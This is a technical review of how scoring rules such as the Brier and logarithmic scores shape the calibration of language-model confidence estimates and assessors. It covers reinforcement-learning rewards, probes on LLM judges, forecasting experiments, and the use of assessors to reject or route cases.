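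They trained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, and accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Before training, the model had mostly stated confidences of 8 or higher. On medical exam questions, which it had not trained on, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On common-sense questions, ECE did not improve (0.282 before and 0.293 after), though AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. Because answers and confidences come from the same parameters, the training can still shift accuracy. Accuracy fell from 66.6% to 65.0% for a newer version of Llama and rose from 66.9% to 68.3% for Gemma-2-9B.

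With only eleven levels, the model usually cannot output its exact success probability. Tan and colleagues prove that, under a proper score, the best available level is one of the two on either side of the true probability, but not necessarily the nearer one. For example, suppose the log score is used and clipping turns a confidence of 10 into 0.999. An answer with a success probability of 0.96 then scores about −0.19 on average if the model outputs 9, and −0.28 if it outputs 10. Under the Brier score, 10 would be the better choice, because regret depends only on the distance between the stated and true probabilities.

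Damani and colleagues tried the same separation with the Brier reward. They started from their correctness-trained model and trained only the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 63.0% to 62.0%, and ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.03 when they trained the answers and confidences together. AUROC was only 0.53. They suggest that the correctness-trained model may have been a poor starting point, or that learning both tasks at once helps each of them, but the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

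Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train the confidence without reinforcement learning. The model answers a question and begins to state a percentage. At that point it has a probability for each possible next token, including the numbers from 0 to 100. Let uᵢ be the probability it gives to the number i, after rescaling so that these probabilities add up to 1. With N = 100, the loss is

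Σ uᵢ(y − i/N)².

This is the average Brier loss over the confidences the model might state. If the answer has success probability p, the expected loss is p(1 − p) + Σ uᵢ(i/N − p)². The second term is the average squared distance between the stated confidence and p, so the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence closest to p. For p = 0.7, a model that states 60% half the time and 80% the other half has an expected loss 0.01 higher than one that always states 70%, although both state 70% on average.

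After Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, ECE on that dataset fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over four other datasets, Llama's ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.13 and Qwen's from 0.31 to 0.25. So a loss with the right minimum was not enough to make Qwen well calibrated, even on the dataset it was trained on.

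### How reinforcement learning can follow the Brier gradient

When a model chooses among fixed options, its probability for the chosen option can serve as its confidence. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith et al., 2026) shows how to train such a model by reinforcement learning so that these probabilities become calibrated. The paper credits the idea to the developer of an open reimplementation of a commercial model.

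Let πₐ be the probability the model gives to option a, and let cₐ be 1 if that option is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model samples an option and earns cₐ − πₐ, its correctness minus its stated probability. The basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, multiplies this reward by the gradient of ln πₐ. Since πₐ∇ln πₐ = ∇πₐ, the average update is

Σ πₐ(cₐ − πₐ)∇ln πₐ = Σ (cₐ − πₐ)∇πₐ = −½∇Σ (πₐ − cₐ)².

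The final sum is the Brier score over all the options, so the average update is half a step down its gradient.

Suppose that, in cases that look the same, option A is right 60% of the time and option B 40%. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, both earn an average of 0 under the new reward, so training doesn't change these probabilities. Under an ordinary correctness reward, A earns an average of 0.6 and B 0.4, so training keeps moving probability to A until it reaches 1. This maximises accuracy but makes the model overconfident.

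Sampling makes these updates noisy, so Antunes and colleagues recommend using the score directly as the loss when the right option is known, and using reinforcement learning only when the outcome of the chosen option is all that can be observed. A similar identity connects ConfTuner to reinforcement learning. If a model samples the confidence i and receives the reward −(y − i/N)², the average update is Σ −(y − i/N)²∇uᵢ, which is a gradient descent step on ConfTuner's loss. ConfTuner can compute this sum without sampling because the reward for every possible confidence is known once someone has marked the answer right or wrong.

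### Dividing rewards by their standard deviation

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, compares several responses to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and, in its standard form, also divides by the group's standard deviation. Dividing keeps updates similar in size, but it can undo the effect of a proper score.

Suppose an answer has a 0.7 probability of being correct. The model keeps the answer fixed and samples two confidences, 0.6 and 0.8, each 0.1 away from that probability. If the answer is right, the Brier rewards are −0.16 for 0.6 and −0.04 for 0.8. If it is wrong, they are −0.36 and −0.64. The table shows how strongly training favours the higher confidence.

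| Update for a confidence of 0.8 | Answer right (70%) | Answer wrong (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group average | +0.06 | −0.14 | 0 |
| After dividing by standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Before the division, the rare wrong answers have larger effects than the common right ones, and the two balance. The division makes both effects the same size, so the more common outcome determines the direction of the average update. With two sampled confidences, the average update is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 in favour of the higher one, for any two values and any strictly proper score. The stated confidence therefore moves toward 1 when p is above one half and toward 0 when p is below, as it also does under absolute error.

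This case arises whenever all responses in a group share one outcome. It applies to forecasts of news events, as in the five-rule study by Turtel and colleagues, and to fixed answers. If the responses contain different answers, a group usually includes both right and wrong ones, which share a single divisor, so the distortion is smaller but does not disappear. When the success probability is 0.95, about 19% of groups of 32 responses contain only right answers. Their rewards differ only because the confidences differ, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it magnifies the push toward higher confidence. Groups that contain errors have a larger standard deviation, which shrinks the opposing push.

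Tan and colleagues left out the division, and so did Damani and colleagues, who thought this might help the model learn from cases where its confidence was very wrong. Tan and colleagues prove that multiplying every reward by the same positive constant and adding another constant changes neither the best confidence nor the best answer.

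## Experiments that change only the scoring rule

The weight functions imply that the logarithmic and Brier scores should produce similar assessors when data are plentiful and the assessor is flexible. Otherwise, the assessors should differ most at probabilities near 0 and 1. Testing this requires training assessors that differ only in their loss. Damani and colleagues came closest to this design when they trained confidence classifiers to compare with their combined reward.

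### Two losses on the same answers

Damani and colleagues took a language model trained only for correctness, kept its answers fixed, and trained two classifiers to predict which answers were right. Each classifier started as a copy of Qwen2.5-7B and received the question with the model's full solution. One minimized the logarithmic score and the other the Brier score. They did this for a model trained on HotpotQA and again for one trained on 15,000 mathematics problems.

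| Training data | Test data | ECE, log | ECE, Brier | Brier score, log | Brier score, Brier | AUROC, log | AUROC, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Familiar | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| HotpotQA | Unfamiliar | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Mathematics | Familiar | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics | Unfamiliar | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

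On familiar data the two losses gave nearly the same result, as expected from the weight functions when a classifier is flexible and its success rates are not close to 0 or 1. The HotpotQA gap of 0.02 in ECE means little, because chance alone produces an ECE of 0.03 or more on 1,000 test questions. On 500 other questions with some paragraphs removed, which match the training data more closely, the Brier classifier did slightly better (0.12 against 0.13).

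On unfamiliar data the averages point in opposite directions. The results for each dataset show why.

| Unfamiliar dataset | HotpotQA: answers right | ECE, log | ECE, Brier | Mathematics: answers right | ECE, log | ECE, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.64 | 0.06 | 15% | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| TriviaQA | 62% | 0.15 | 0.37 | 58% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.18 | 0.42 | 89% | 0.34 | 0.45 |
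| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 40% | 0.16 | 0.21 | 50% | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| MATH-500 | 39% | 0.22 | 0.29 | – | – | – |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80% | 0.07 | 0.63 | – | – | – |
| HotpotQA | – | – | – | 50% | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The logarithmic classifier had the lower ECE in nine of the eleven comparisons, and both exceptions were on SimpleQA. Without SimpleQA, it would also have an ECE about 0.05 lower for the mathematics-trained pair.

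Much of the difference seems to come from how high or low the outputs were overall. On CommonsenseQA, the HotpotQA-trained Brier classifier had an ECE of 0.42, although 91% of the answers were right. Because only 9% were wrong, overconfidence can explain at most 0.09 of that error. The outputs must therefore have been far too low. On SimpleQA, the model was seldom right, so low outputs were accurate whether or not the classifier recognized hard questions. The mathematics-trained Brier classifier had an ECE of 0.11 on SimpleQA but an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance.

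A classifier that gives low outputs to anything unfamiliar will look good on hard datasets and bad on easy ones, whichever loss it was trained with. Strict propriety guarantees nothing about questions unlike the training data, and the weight functions give no reason to expect the Brier score to produce lower outputs on such questions. Each setting has only one classifier per loss, so the difference in output level could also be due to chance in training. The confidence intervals that Damani and colleagues report do not cover variation between training runs.

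### Five rules for forecasting news

Turtel and colleagues compared more scoring rules on a different task. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to forecast news events, such as whether the US government would suspend a tariff by a given date. The model read news summaries from before a cutoff date, wrote out its reasoning and stated a probability. They scored that probability against the actual outcome and used the score as the reward.

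All five versions started from the same model and used the same 7,076 training questions, learning rate and number of training steps. Besides the three standard rules, Turtel and colleagues used two from the beta family, one with α = 2 and β = 8 and one with α = β = 8. They tested each model on 965 other questions, sampling five responses to each. They report the logarithmic score as a negative number, where higher is better; the table reverses the sign.

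| Training rule | Logarithmic loss | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.513 | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta (2, 8) | 0.522 | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta (8, 8) | 0.554 | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| None (original model) | 0.559 | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

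The event happened in 28.5% of the test questions. Predicting 0.285 for every question would give a logarithmic loss of 0.598 and a Brier score of 0.204, so all the models had learned something about individual events.

Some of these results fit the weight functions well. Four of the rules treat probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. The logarithmic score puts the most weight there, followed by the Brier, spherical and beta (8, 8) scores, and the logarithmic losses of the trained models follow the same order. The beta (8, 8) rule's weight at a probability of 0.1 is about 1/800 of the Brier weight, so training hardly distinguished a forecast of 0.05 from one of 0.15. Such distinctions were important because most of the events did not happen, and the model trained on this rule had the worst calibration of the five. The beta (2, 8) rule has 12 times as much weight at 0.1 as at 0.5, and the model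 trained on it was almost as well calibrated as the one trained on the logarithmic score.

The log-trained model had a lower ECE than the Brier-trained one, and the scoring rules' weights do not explain why. ECE counts a gap of 0.05 equally at every probability, as the Brier score's constant weight does, so one might have expected the Brier-trained model to have the lower ECE.

Training on a rule did not always produce the best model under that rule. Turtel and colleagues scored every model under all five rules. With all five responses counted, the log-trained and Brier-trained models came first under their own rules, but the other three models did not. The beta (8, 8) model had the worst beta (8, 8) score of the five, so its rule was a poor training signal even for improving that score. With only one response per question, the spherical and beta (2, 8) models came first under their own rules,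 and the log-trained and Brier-trained models no longer did.

The log-trained and Brier-trained models differ by 0.0005 in Brier score, which is too small a gap to rank them. The 95% interval for the log-trained model's improvement over the original model is far wider, running from 0.012 to 0.030.

### Bias, information and noise

Forecasters with the same Brier score can be wrong in different ways. Suppose half the events in a set have a true probability of 0.2 and half have 0.4, and three forecasters each make one kind of error:

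- Bias: the first states 0.3 and 0.5, always 0.1 too high.
- Noise: the second is right on average, but each forecast is randomly 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low.
- Missing information: the third cannot tell the two kinds of event apart and states 0.3 for all of them.

All three have an expected Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.20 for a perfect forecaster. In Murphy's decomposition, the first forecaster's extra 0.01 is miscalibration and the third's is missing resolution. The second forecaster's is half miscalibration and half missing resolution, because its forecasts of 0.3 cover both kinds of event. Averaging many forecasts of the same event would eliminate the second forecaster's extra 0.01 but would not help the other two.

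Turtel and colleagues, including Ville Satopää, estimated these components with a method that Satopää and others published in 2021. It treats each forecast as a normally distributed signal about the event. Bias is a constant shift in the signal, information is the part that varies with the outcome, and noise is the variation unrelated to the outcome. The table shows each component's improvement over the original model as a percentage of that model's Brier score. Negative values are losses.

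| Training rule | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta (2, 8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta (8, 8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Reducing bias brought the largest gain under every rule, though for beta (8, 8) using more information helped about as much. Apart from bias reduction, the log-trained model improved mainly by becoming less noisy and the Brier-trained model by using more information. Their total gains were almost equal.

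The weight functions may explain the difference in noise. The Brier score penalizes random errors of a given size equally at all probabilities, while the logarithmic score penalizes them much more near 0 and 1. Training on the logarithmic score therefore penalizes inconsistent forecasts of unlikely events far more than training on the Brier score does.

### Repeated runs and shared settings

The five-rule comparison used one training run per rule. As a check, Turtel and colleagues trained the logarithmic and Brier versions three times each with different random seeds.

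| Measure | Logarithmic, mean | Logarithmic, range | Brier, mean | Brier, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic loss | 0.513 | 0.510–0.518 | 0.524 | 0.520–0.527 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.164–0.167 | 0.166 | 0.164–0.168 |
| ECE | 0.043 | 0.031–0.063 | 0.066 | 0.059–0.073 |
| AUROC | 0.740 | 0.735–0.743 | 0.740 | 0.733–0.752 |

The Brier-trained model's lead in AUROC disappeared. The log-trained runs kept their lead in average ECE, but the ranges overlapped. A lead at least this large appears in 2 of the 20 ways of dividing the six runs into two groups of three, so it would occur 10% of the time if the scoring rule made no difference. The clearest difference was in logarithmic loss, where every log-trained run beat every Brier-trained run. The Brier-trained runs had no matching advantage in Brier score.

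Compared with the log-trained models, the Brier-trained models again gained from information (2.5%) but lost through noise (2.3%). They also lost 1.2% through bias. The noise helps explain why the AUROCs were equal, since it can cancel the effect of extra information on the ranking.

However, the extra information may come from longer reasoning rather than from the scoring rule's weights. The Brier-trained model in the main comparison wrote 2.4 times as much as the log-trained one, and the beta (8, 8) model wrote the most. These two models also had the largest gains from information, and the added length may have helped them make better use of the news summaries. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that the models used unequal amounts of computation, and their experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of the rule.

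Comparing two losses under the same settings can be unfair, because a learning rate that suits one may be too low for the other. The logarithmic weight is at least twice the Brier weight at every probability, so the same spread of forecasts produces larger differences in reward. Training on the logarithmic score therefore takes larger steps unless the optimizer rescales these differences. In *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, Hui and Belkin (2020) kept the published settings for cross-entropy but had to raise the learning rate for squared loss. Turtel and colleagues did not tune the settings separately for each rule, so a learning rate that was too low could account for part of the Brier-trained model's higher ECE.

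Clipping the probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999 also removed the largest logarithmic penalties, so the results may understate how differently the unclipped score behaves.

### From news events to classifier correctness

These models predicted news events, not whether a classifier was right, but the tasks are similar. Each has a yes-or-no outcome that the forecast cannot influence, and the logarithmic and Brier scores treat the two outcomes symmetrically. For these scores, predicting events that happen 28.5% of the time is therefore the same problem as predicting the correctness of a base classifier that is wrong 28.5% of the time. The beta (2, 8) rule is not symmetric, so a developer would have to swap its parameters to emphasize high success probabilities instead.

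Many base classifiers are wrong much less often than the 28.5% event rate in these 965 questions. The strongest prediction from the weight functions is that the logarithmic score will better separate a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, and these questions can hardly test it.

The findings on noise may carry over least to ordinary assessors. A language model that samples its reasoning can give different probabilities for the same question. Taking the median of five responses raised AUROC from 0.751 to 0.771 for the Brier-trained model and from 0.741 to 0.752 for the log-trained one. An ordinary assessor has no sampling noise to remove, because it computes its output directly and gives the same probability each time. A small training set can still make its predictions noisy, but these experiments did not vary the amount of data.

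### Probes on language-model judges

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested correctness prediction more directly in *Calibrating LLM Judges*. Their base classifiers were language models that judge which of two responses is better. For each judge, they trained a probe, a linear function of the judge's internal activations, to predict whether the verdict was right. They used 4,000 labeled verdicts and compared squared loss with binary cross-entropy, which is the logarithmic score. The table gives the ECE.

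| Test data | Llama-70B, log | Llama-70B, squared | Qwen-32B, log | Qwen-32B, squared | GPT-OSS-20B, log | GPT-OSS-20B, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Objective correctness | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| JudgeBench (unfamiliar) | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| RewardBench (unfamiliar) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

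Squared loss did better in eight of the nine comparisons on the first three datasets, often by a wide margin. Cross-entropy did better for all three judges on RewardBench, where the judges were correct about 90% of the time.

The weight functions do not predict such large gaps, which may have come from how Radharapu and colleagues converted the probes' raw outputs to confidences. They clipped each output to between 0 and 1. Clipping suits squared loss, which trains the raw output to approximate the probability, but cross-entropy normally trains a logit. If their cross-entropy probes also produced logits, clipping without first applying the sigmoid would turn a correct probability of 0.5 into 0, 0.6 into 0.41, and anything above 0.73 into 1. Even a perfect probe would then look badly calibrated on hard datasets, but clipping would do little harm on RewardBench, where most verdicts were right.

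Another of their results supports this explanation. For the Llama judge, a focal loss with γ = 20, which also gave right verdicts three times the weight of wrong ones, had a lower ECE than cross-entropy on all four datasets. That loss is far from proper, so its advantage would be hard to explain if the outputs had been converted correctly. Applying the sigmoid to the stored outputs of the cross-entropy probes would show whether the explanation is right.

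### Comparisons that change more than the rule

*Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to rate the correctness of answers from 0 to 10. It chooses a logarithmic reward over squared error because, it reports, squared error often pushes predictions to the extremes. The paper does not support this with a controlled comparison, and squared error is strictly proper, so it should not have this effect. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation would push confidence to the extremes under either score.

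Their own reward also stretches the rating scale. It converts a rating v into the probability 0.1 + 0.08v before scoring it, so the best rating for an answer with a success probability of 0.8 is 8.75, and any answer with a probability above 0.9 should get a 10. Dividing the ratings by ten would therefore give probabilities that are too extreme, even after perfect training.

Rewards that combine correctness with a scoring rule are a less direct test, because changing the rule can also change the answers. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on correctness plus a logarithmic score, scaled down enough to be safe, and compared it with training on correctness plus the Brier score. Accuracy with the logarithmic score was within a percentage point of accuracy with Brier on three datasets, and 2 to 3 points higher at every level of difficulty on DeepMath.

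The two losses have a longer record of comparison in ordinary classifiers. Hui and Belkin found that squared loss matched or beat cross-entropy on accuracy in 22 of 28 tasks in language, speech and vision. Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest output, so it is a poor measure of the quality of the probabilities. *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) measures calibration. On synthetic data, networks trained with squared loss had a smaller calibration error than those trained with cross-entropy and misclassified about the same number of examples.

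Studies in this area usually apply squared loss to a network's raw outputs instead of to sigmoid probabilities. Once a network has separated its training cases, cross-entropy keeps falling as the logits grow. Squared loss on a raw output with a target of 1 is lowest at exactly 1 and rises beyond it, so minimizing it doesn't push the output any higher. The Brier score of a sigmoid probability also keeps falling as the logit grows, so replacing cross-entropy with the Brier score while keeping the sigmoid may not bring the same gain in calibration.

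*Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023) combines the two approaches by adding to cross-entropy the average squared output for the incorrect classes. Compared with cross-entropy alone, the combined loss improved calibration on 83 of 121 datasets and test accuracy on 94. Here too the squared term acts on the raw outputs, and it resembles a penalty on large logits more than a change of weight function. The improvement is therefore weak evidence for the Brier score.

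## Testing assessors and using them to reject or route cases

Average scores are comparable only between assessors of the same base classifier, because the uncertainty term differs between classifiers. They also combine performance at all decision thresholds, though many users need only one.

### Comparing scores across base classifiers

If a base classifier is right with frequency c, an assessor that always outputs c has an expected Brier score of c(1 − c). That is 0.0475 for a classifier that is right 95% of the time and 0.25 for one that is right half the time. If trained assessors score 0.045 on the first classifier and 0.20 on the second, the first assessor has the lower loss but has barely improved on a constant guess.

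The Brier skill score expresses this improvement as a share of the constant guess's loss:

skill = 1 − Brier score / (c(1 − c))

On this scale, the constant guess scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. The two assessors score 0.05 and 0.20, which reverses their ranking.

Robert Winkler proposed another correction in 1994, and Pacchiardi and colleagues use it in PredictaBoard. For a stated probability q and correctness label y, the score of one case is

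[(c − y)² − (q − y)²] / T,

where T is (1 − c)² if q is above c, and c² otherwise. The numerator is the constant guess's Brier loss minus the assessor's. T is the largest reduction possible on that side of c, so a perfect assessor scores 1 on every case. Higher is again better, and with c fixed in advance the expected score is still highest only when q equals the true success probability.

The two corrections can disagree because Winkler's weights the two sides of c differently. At c = 0.95, T is 361 times smaller above c than below it, so a right answer given 0.99 scores 0.96 and a wrong one given 0.99 scores −31. In the earlier example, the base classifier is right on 95% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones. Assessor B, which outputs exactly those rates, has a skill score of 0.14 and a Winkler score of 0.30. Assessor C, which outputs 0.99 and 0.45, has a skill score of 0.01 and a Winkler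 score of 0.25. C's Winkler score stays close to B's because most of C's miscalibration is on the hard cases, where its output is below the overall success rate and so miscalibration counts for little.

AUROC avoids the problem because it depends only on the order of the outputs, so a perfect ranking gets 1 whatever the success rate. But it does not measure how close the outputs are to the actual outcomes. *100 instances is all you need* gives the extreme example of an assessor that outputs 0.51 for every right answer and 0.49 for every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, but its Brier score is 0.24. On a classifier that is right 95% of the time, that is about five times the loss from always guessing 0.95.

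### When ranking is enough

Whether this matters depends on the use.

| Use | What the assessor must get right |
|---|---|
| Review the 100 least reliable answers each day | Order |
| Accept answers above a threshold chosen on labeled cases | Order, while conditions stay the same |
| Accept answers above a threshold computed from costs | Probabilities near the threshold |
| Choose between two models for each case | Probabilities for both models |
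| Forecast the number of errors in a batch | Average probability |

An accuracy-rejection curve directly tests how well an assessor ranks cases. To draw one, a developer rejects all cases where the assessor's output is below a threshold, plots the base classifier's accuracy on the remaining cases against the share rejected, and repeats this for every threshold. The curve starts at the classifier's overall accuracy, and a good ranking makes it rise quickly.

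The curve also gives the largest share of cases that a user could accept without exceeding a chosen error rate. With assessor B, a user who tolerates 5% errors can accept the easy half of the cases, and one who tolerates 20% can accept all of them. Assessor C gives the same shares because it ranks the cases the same way. With assessor A, which outputs 0.80 for every case, a user who tolerates 5% errors can accept none.

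These shares depend on using the best threshold for the test cases, which a developer can find only after marking the answers. In practice, someone has to choose the threshold beforehand, and a miscalibrated assessor may then not achieve the share shown on its curve.

The area under the curve averages accuracy over all rejection rates. It is about 0.90 for B, but a useless assessor paired with a base classifier that is right 91% of the time would get about 0.91. The area therefore measures the classifier and assessor as a pair. Pacchiardi and colleagues chose joint measures because, if they ranked pairs by the assessor's accuracy alone, a language model that always fails would come first, since its results are perfectly predictable.

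### Rejecting cases with an overconfident assessor

The user in the earlier example, with a threshold of 0.9, has a loss of 10 for each wrong answer accepted and 1 for each review. Two assessors score three groups of 1,000 answers each. One assessor is calibrated. The other ranks the groups correctly, but its logits are twice as large as they should be.

| Success probability | Calibrated output | Overconfident output | Errors if accepted |
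|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.997 | 50 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.970 | 150 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.692 | 400 |

With the calibrated assessor, the user accepts only the top group. The errors cost 500 and the reviews 2,000, for a total of 2,500. With the overconfident assessor, the user also accepts the middle group, so the errors cost 2,000 and the reviews 1,000. The total of 3,000 equals the cost of reviewing every answer, so overconfidence cancels the assessor's whole benefit. The error rate among accepted answers also doubles, from 5% to 10%.

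Both assessors have the same AUROC and accuracy-rejection curve, so neither measure would show the difference. Raising the threshold to 0.988 would make the overconfident assessor's decisions correct. The developer would need labeled cases to find that value, and could also use them to recalibrate the assessor.

Rejection can save computation as well as prevent errors. According to *100 instances is all you need*, Zhou and colleagues' small assessors could reject almost half of the failures before the much larger language models ran. The net saving also depends on how many correct answers an assessor rejects.

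### Routing cases to another model

A rejected case can go to another model instead of a person. Suppose a small model answers a question correctly with probability 0.80 and a large one with probability 0.95, and running the large model costs 1 more. If a wrong answer costs 10, using the large model lowers the expected cost of errors by 1.5, which is more than the extra 1 it costs to run. If the small model's assessor produces logits twice as large as they should be, it outputs 0.94 instead of 0.80. The estimated saving is then only 0.09, less than the extra running cost, so the question stays with the small model.

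Ranking each model's cases well doesn't prevent this mistake, because routing compares one assessor's output with another's. Two assessors with perfect AUROCs can still send most cases to the wrong model if one is more overconfident than the other.

Pacchiardi and colleagues trace the idea to "delegating classifiers", proposed in 2004, which passed difficult cases on to specialised classifiers. They note that many current routers for language models choose the model most likely to succeed without estimating each model's probability of success. Such a router doesn't need calibrated probabilities to make that choice, but a user can't easily adjust it when prices or the consequences of errors change.

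### PredictaBoard

PredictaBoard contains results for 41 language models on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. It also has results for 38 of those models on 5,761 problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained 12 assessors for each model on part of MMLU-Pro, which made 492 model-assessor pairs. Each assessor combined one of four ways of turning the question's text into numbers with either XGBoost or one of two versions of logistic regression.

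On new MMLU-Pro questions, most of these assessors did about as well as chance or a constant guess. The best had AUROCs near 0.7 and Winkler scores near 0.15. XGBoost had lower Winkler scores than logistic regression, which Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute to XGBoost's poor calibration. Manokhin also found that XGBoost was poorly calibrated in tests of ordinary classifiers.

The best pairs did well at an error tolerance of 20%, but that was not very demanding, because the most accurate language model was already wrong only 25% of the time. At 10% the share of accepted questions dropped sharply, and below 5% it was near zero for every assessor. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the tolerance, so the best pair at 20% may not be the best at 5%.

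More accurate language models tended to be more predictable. Every assessor with a high AUROC was assessing an accurate model. For the weak models, no assessor beat a constant guess on Winkler's score, and the richest representation of the text gave the worst results. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that the assessors were overfitting because those models' errors had little pattern to learn.

They also looked at the largest mistakes of a leading pair, a version of GPT-4o and a logistic regression assessor. The questions that GPT-4o got wrong despite high assessor estimates were short, and many looked straightforward. Those it got right despite low estimates, some around 0.35, were very long, and many concerned law or engineering. They attribute these mismatches to GPT-4o because the assessor's estimates were reasonable. The assessor may instead have learned that long questions are usually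 harder, which helps on average but not on the exceptions.

When Pacchiardi and colleagues applied the same assessors to BIG-Bench Hard, the accepted shares fell further and calibration worsened most. Different pairs performed best. The three versions of GPT-4o have no results on this benchmark, so weaker base models may explain part of the fall in the best shares.

Pacchiardi and colleagues cite earlier work, from 2022, in which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, without reference to any particular answer. The predictions were satisfactory on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

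### Describing questions by their demands

One response is to give the assessor features that mean the same thing in every task. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (preprint 2025; *Nature*, April 2026), a language model uses written rubrics to rate each question from 0 to 5 or higher on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of social science it requires. A nineteenth feature records how hard it is to guess the answer.

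The researchers tested three kinds of assessor on 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The first was a random forest given only the 19 ratings. The second was a random forest given averaged word embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meanings of words. The third was a language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on the text of the questions. The table shows averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

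| Test questions | Ratings, AUROC | Ratings, ECE | Embeddings, AUROC | Embeddings, ECE | Fine-tuned, AUROC | Fine-tuned, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.12 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings ranked the answers as well as fine-tuning did. Training took 4 seconds per language model, not counting the work of rating the questions, instead of 300 hours on a GPU. The advantage of the ratings grew as the questions became less familiar.

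Assessors may get part of their AUROC on familiar tasks by telling easy benchmarks from hard ones, because the test mixes questions from all 20. That ability would not help a user who works with only one kind of question. The same mixing may help explain how assessors that use embeddings could do worse than chance on new benchmarks. Leaving an easy benchmark out of training lowers the success rate in the remaining data, which can make an assessor's outputs too low on that benchmark, where they should be high. Pooling the results from all the left-out benchmarks would then put many cases in the wrong order.

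Moving from familiar tasks to new benchmarks affected the ratings-based assessor's ranking and calibration differently for each model. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71, but the ECE hardly changed, from 0.011 to 0.015. For GPT-4o, the AUROC fell less, from 0.88 to 0.83, and the ECE rose more, from 0.014 to 0.058. Testing only one of these properties would have led to the wrong conclusion about one of the models.

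The researchers attribute the losses mainly to gaps in the training data. No benchmark covers every combination of demands, and few questions were hard enough to challenge the strongest models. They expect broader data to raise performance on new tasks to the level on familiar ones, but they have not tested this.

### One assessor for many language models

All of these assessors need a large set of results from the language model they assess. *100 instances is all you need* reduces this requirement with a generic assessor, which learns from the results of many language models. Its input describes the question and lists which of 100 reference questions the model answered correctly. To predict whether a new model will answer other questions correctly, a developer runs it on those 100 questions and gives the results to the trained assessor.

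The researchers tested this on one collection of 4,285 questions with results from 30 language models and another of 37,529 reasoning questions with results from 14 OpenAI models. To make the test difficult, they held out models unlike those used in training. For the reasoning questions, for example, they trained on older models and tested on four versions of GPT-4.

On familiar kinds of question, an assessor built for one language model always had a higher AUROC than the generic assessor, but usually by a small margin. For the reasoning collection, the specific assessor used about 26,000 marked answers from each new model, while the generic one used 100. These figures somewhat overstate how much data the generic assessor saves, because specific assessors trained on only 3,000 answers did nearly as well as those trained on the full set. Choosing the reference questions at random worked about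 as well as using more elaborate methods.

No approach was consistently best on unfamiliar kinds of question. Sometimes an assessor trained only on the new model's 100 answers did better than one trained on thousands, which suggests that the assessors trained on more answers had learned patterns specific to their training tasks. The study measured only AUROC, so it doesn't show whether the generic assessor's probabilities are accurate enough for a cost threshold or for routing.

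### The 2026 prediction competition

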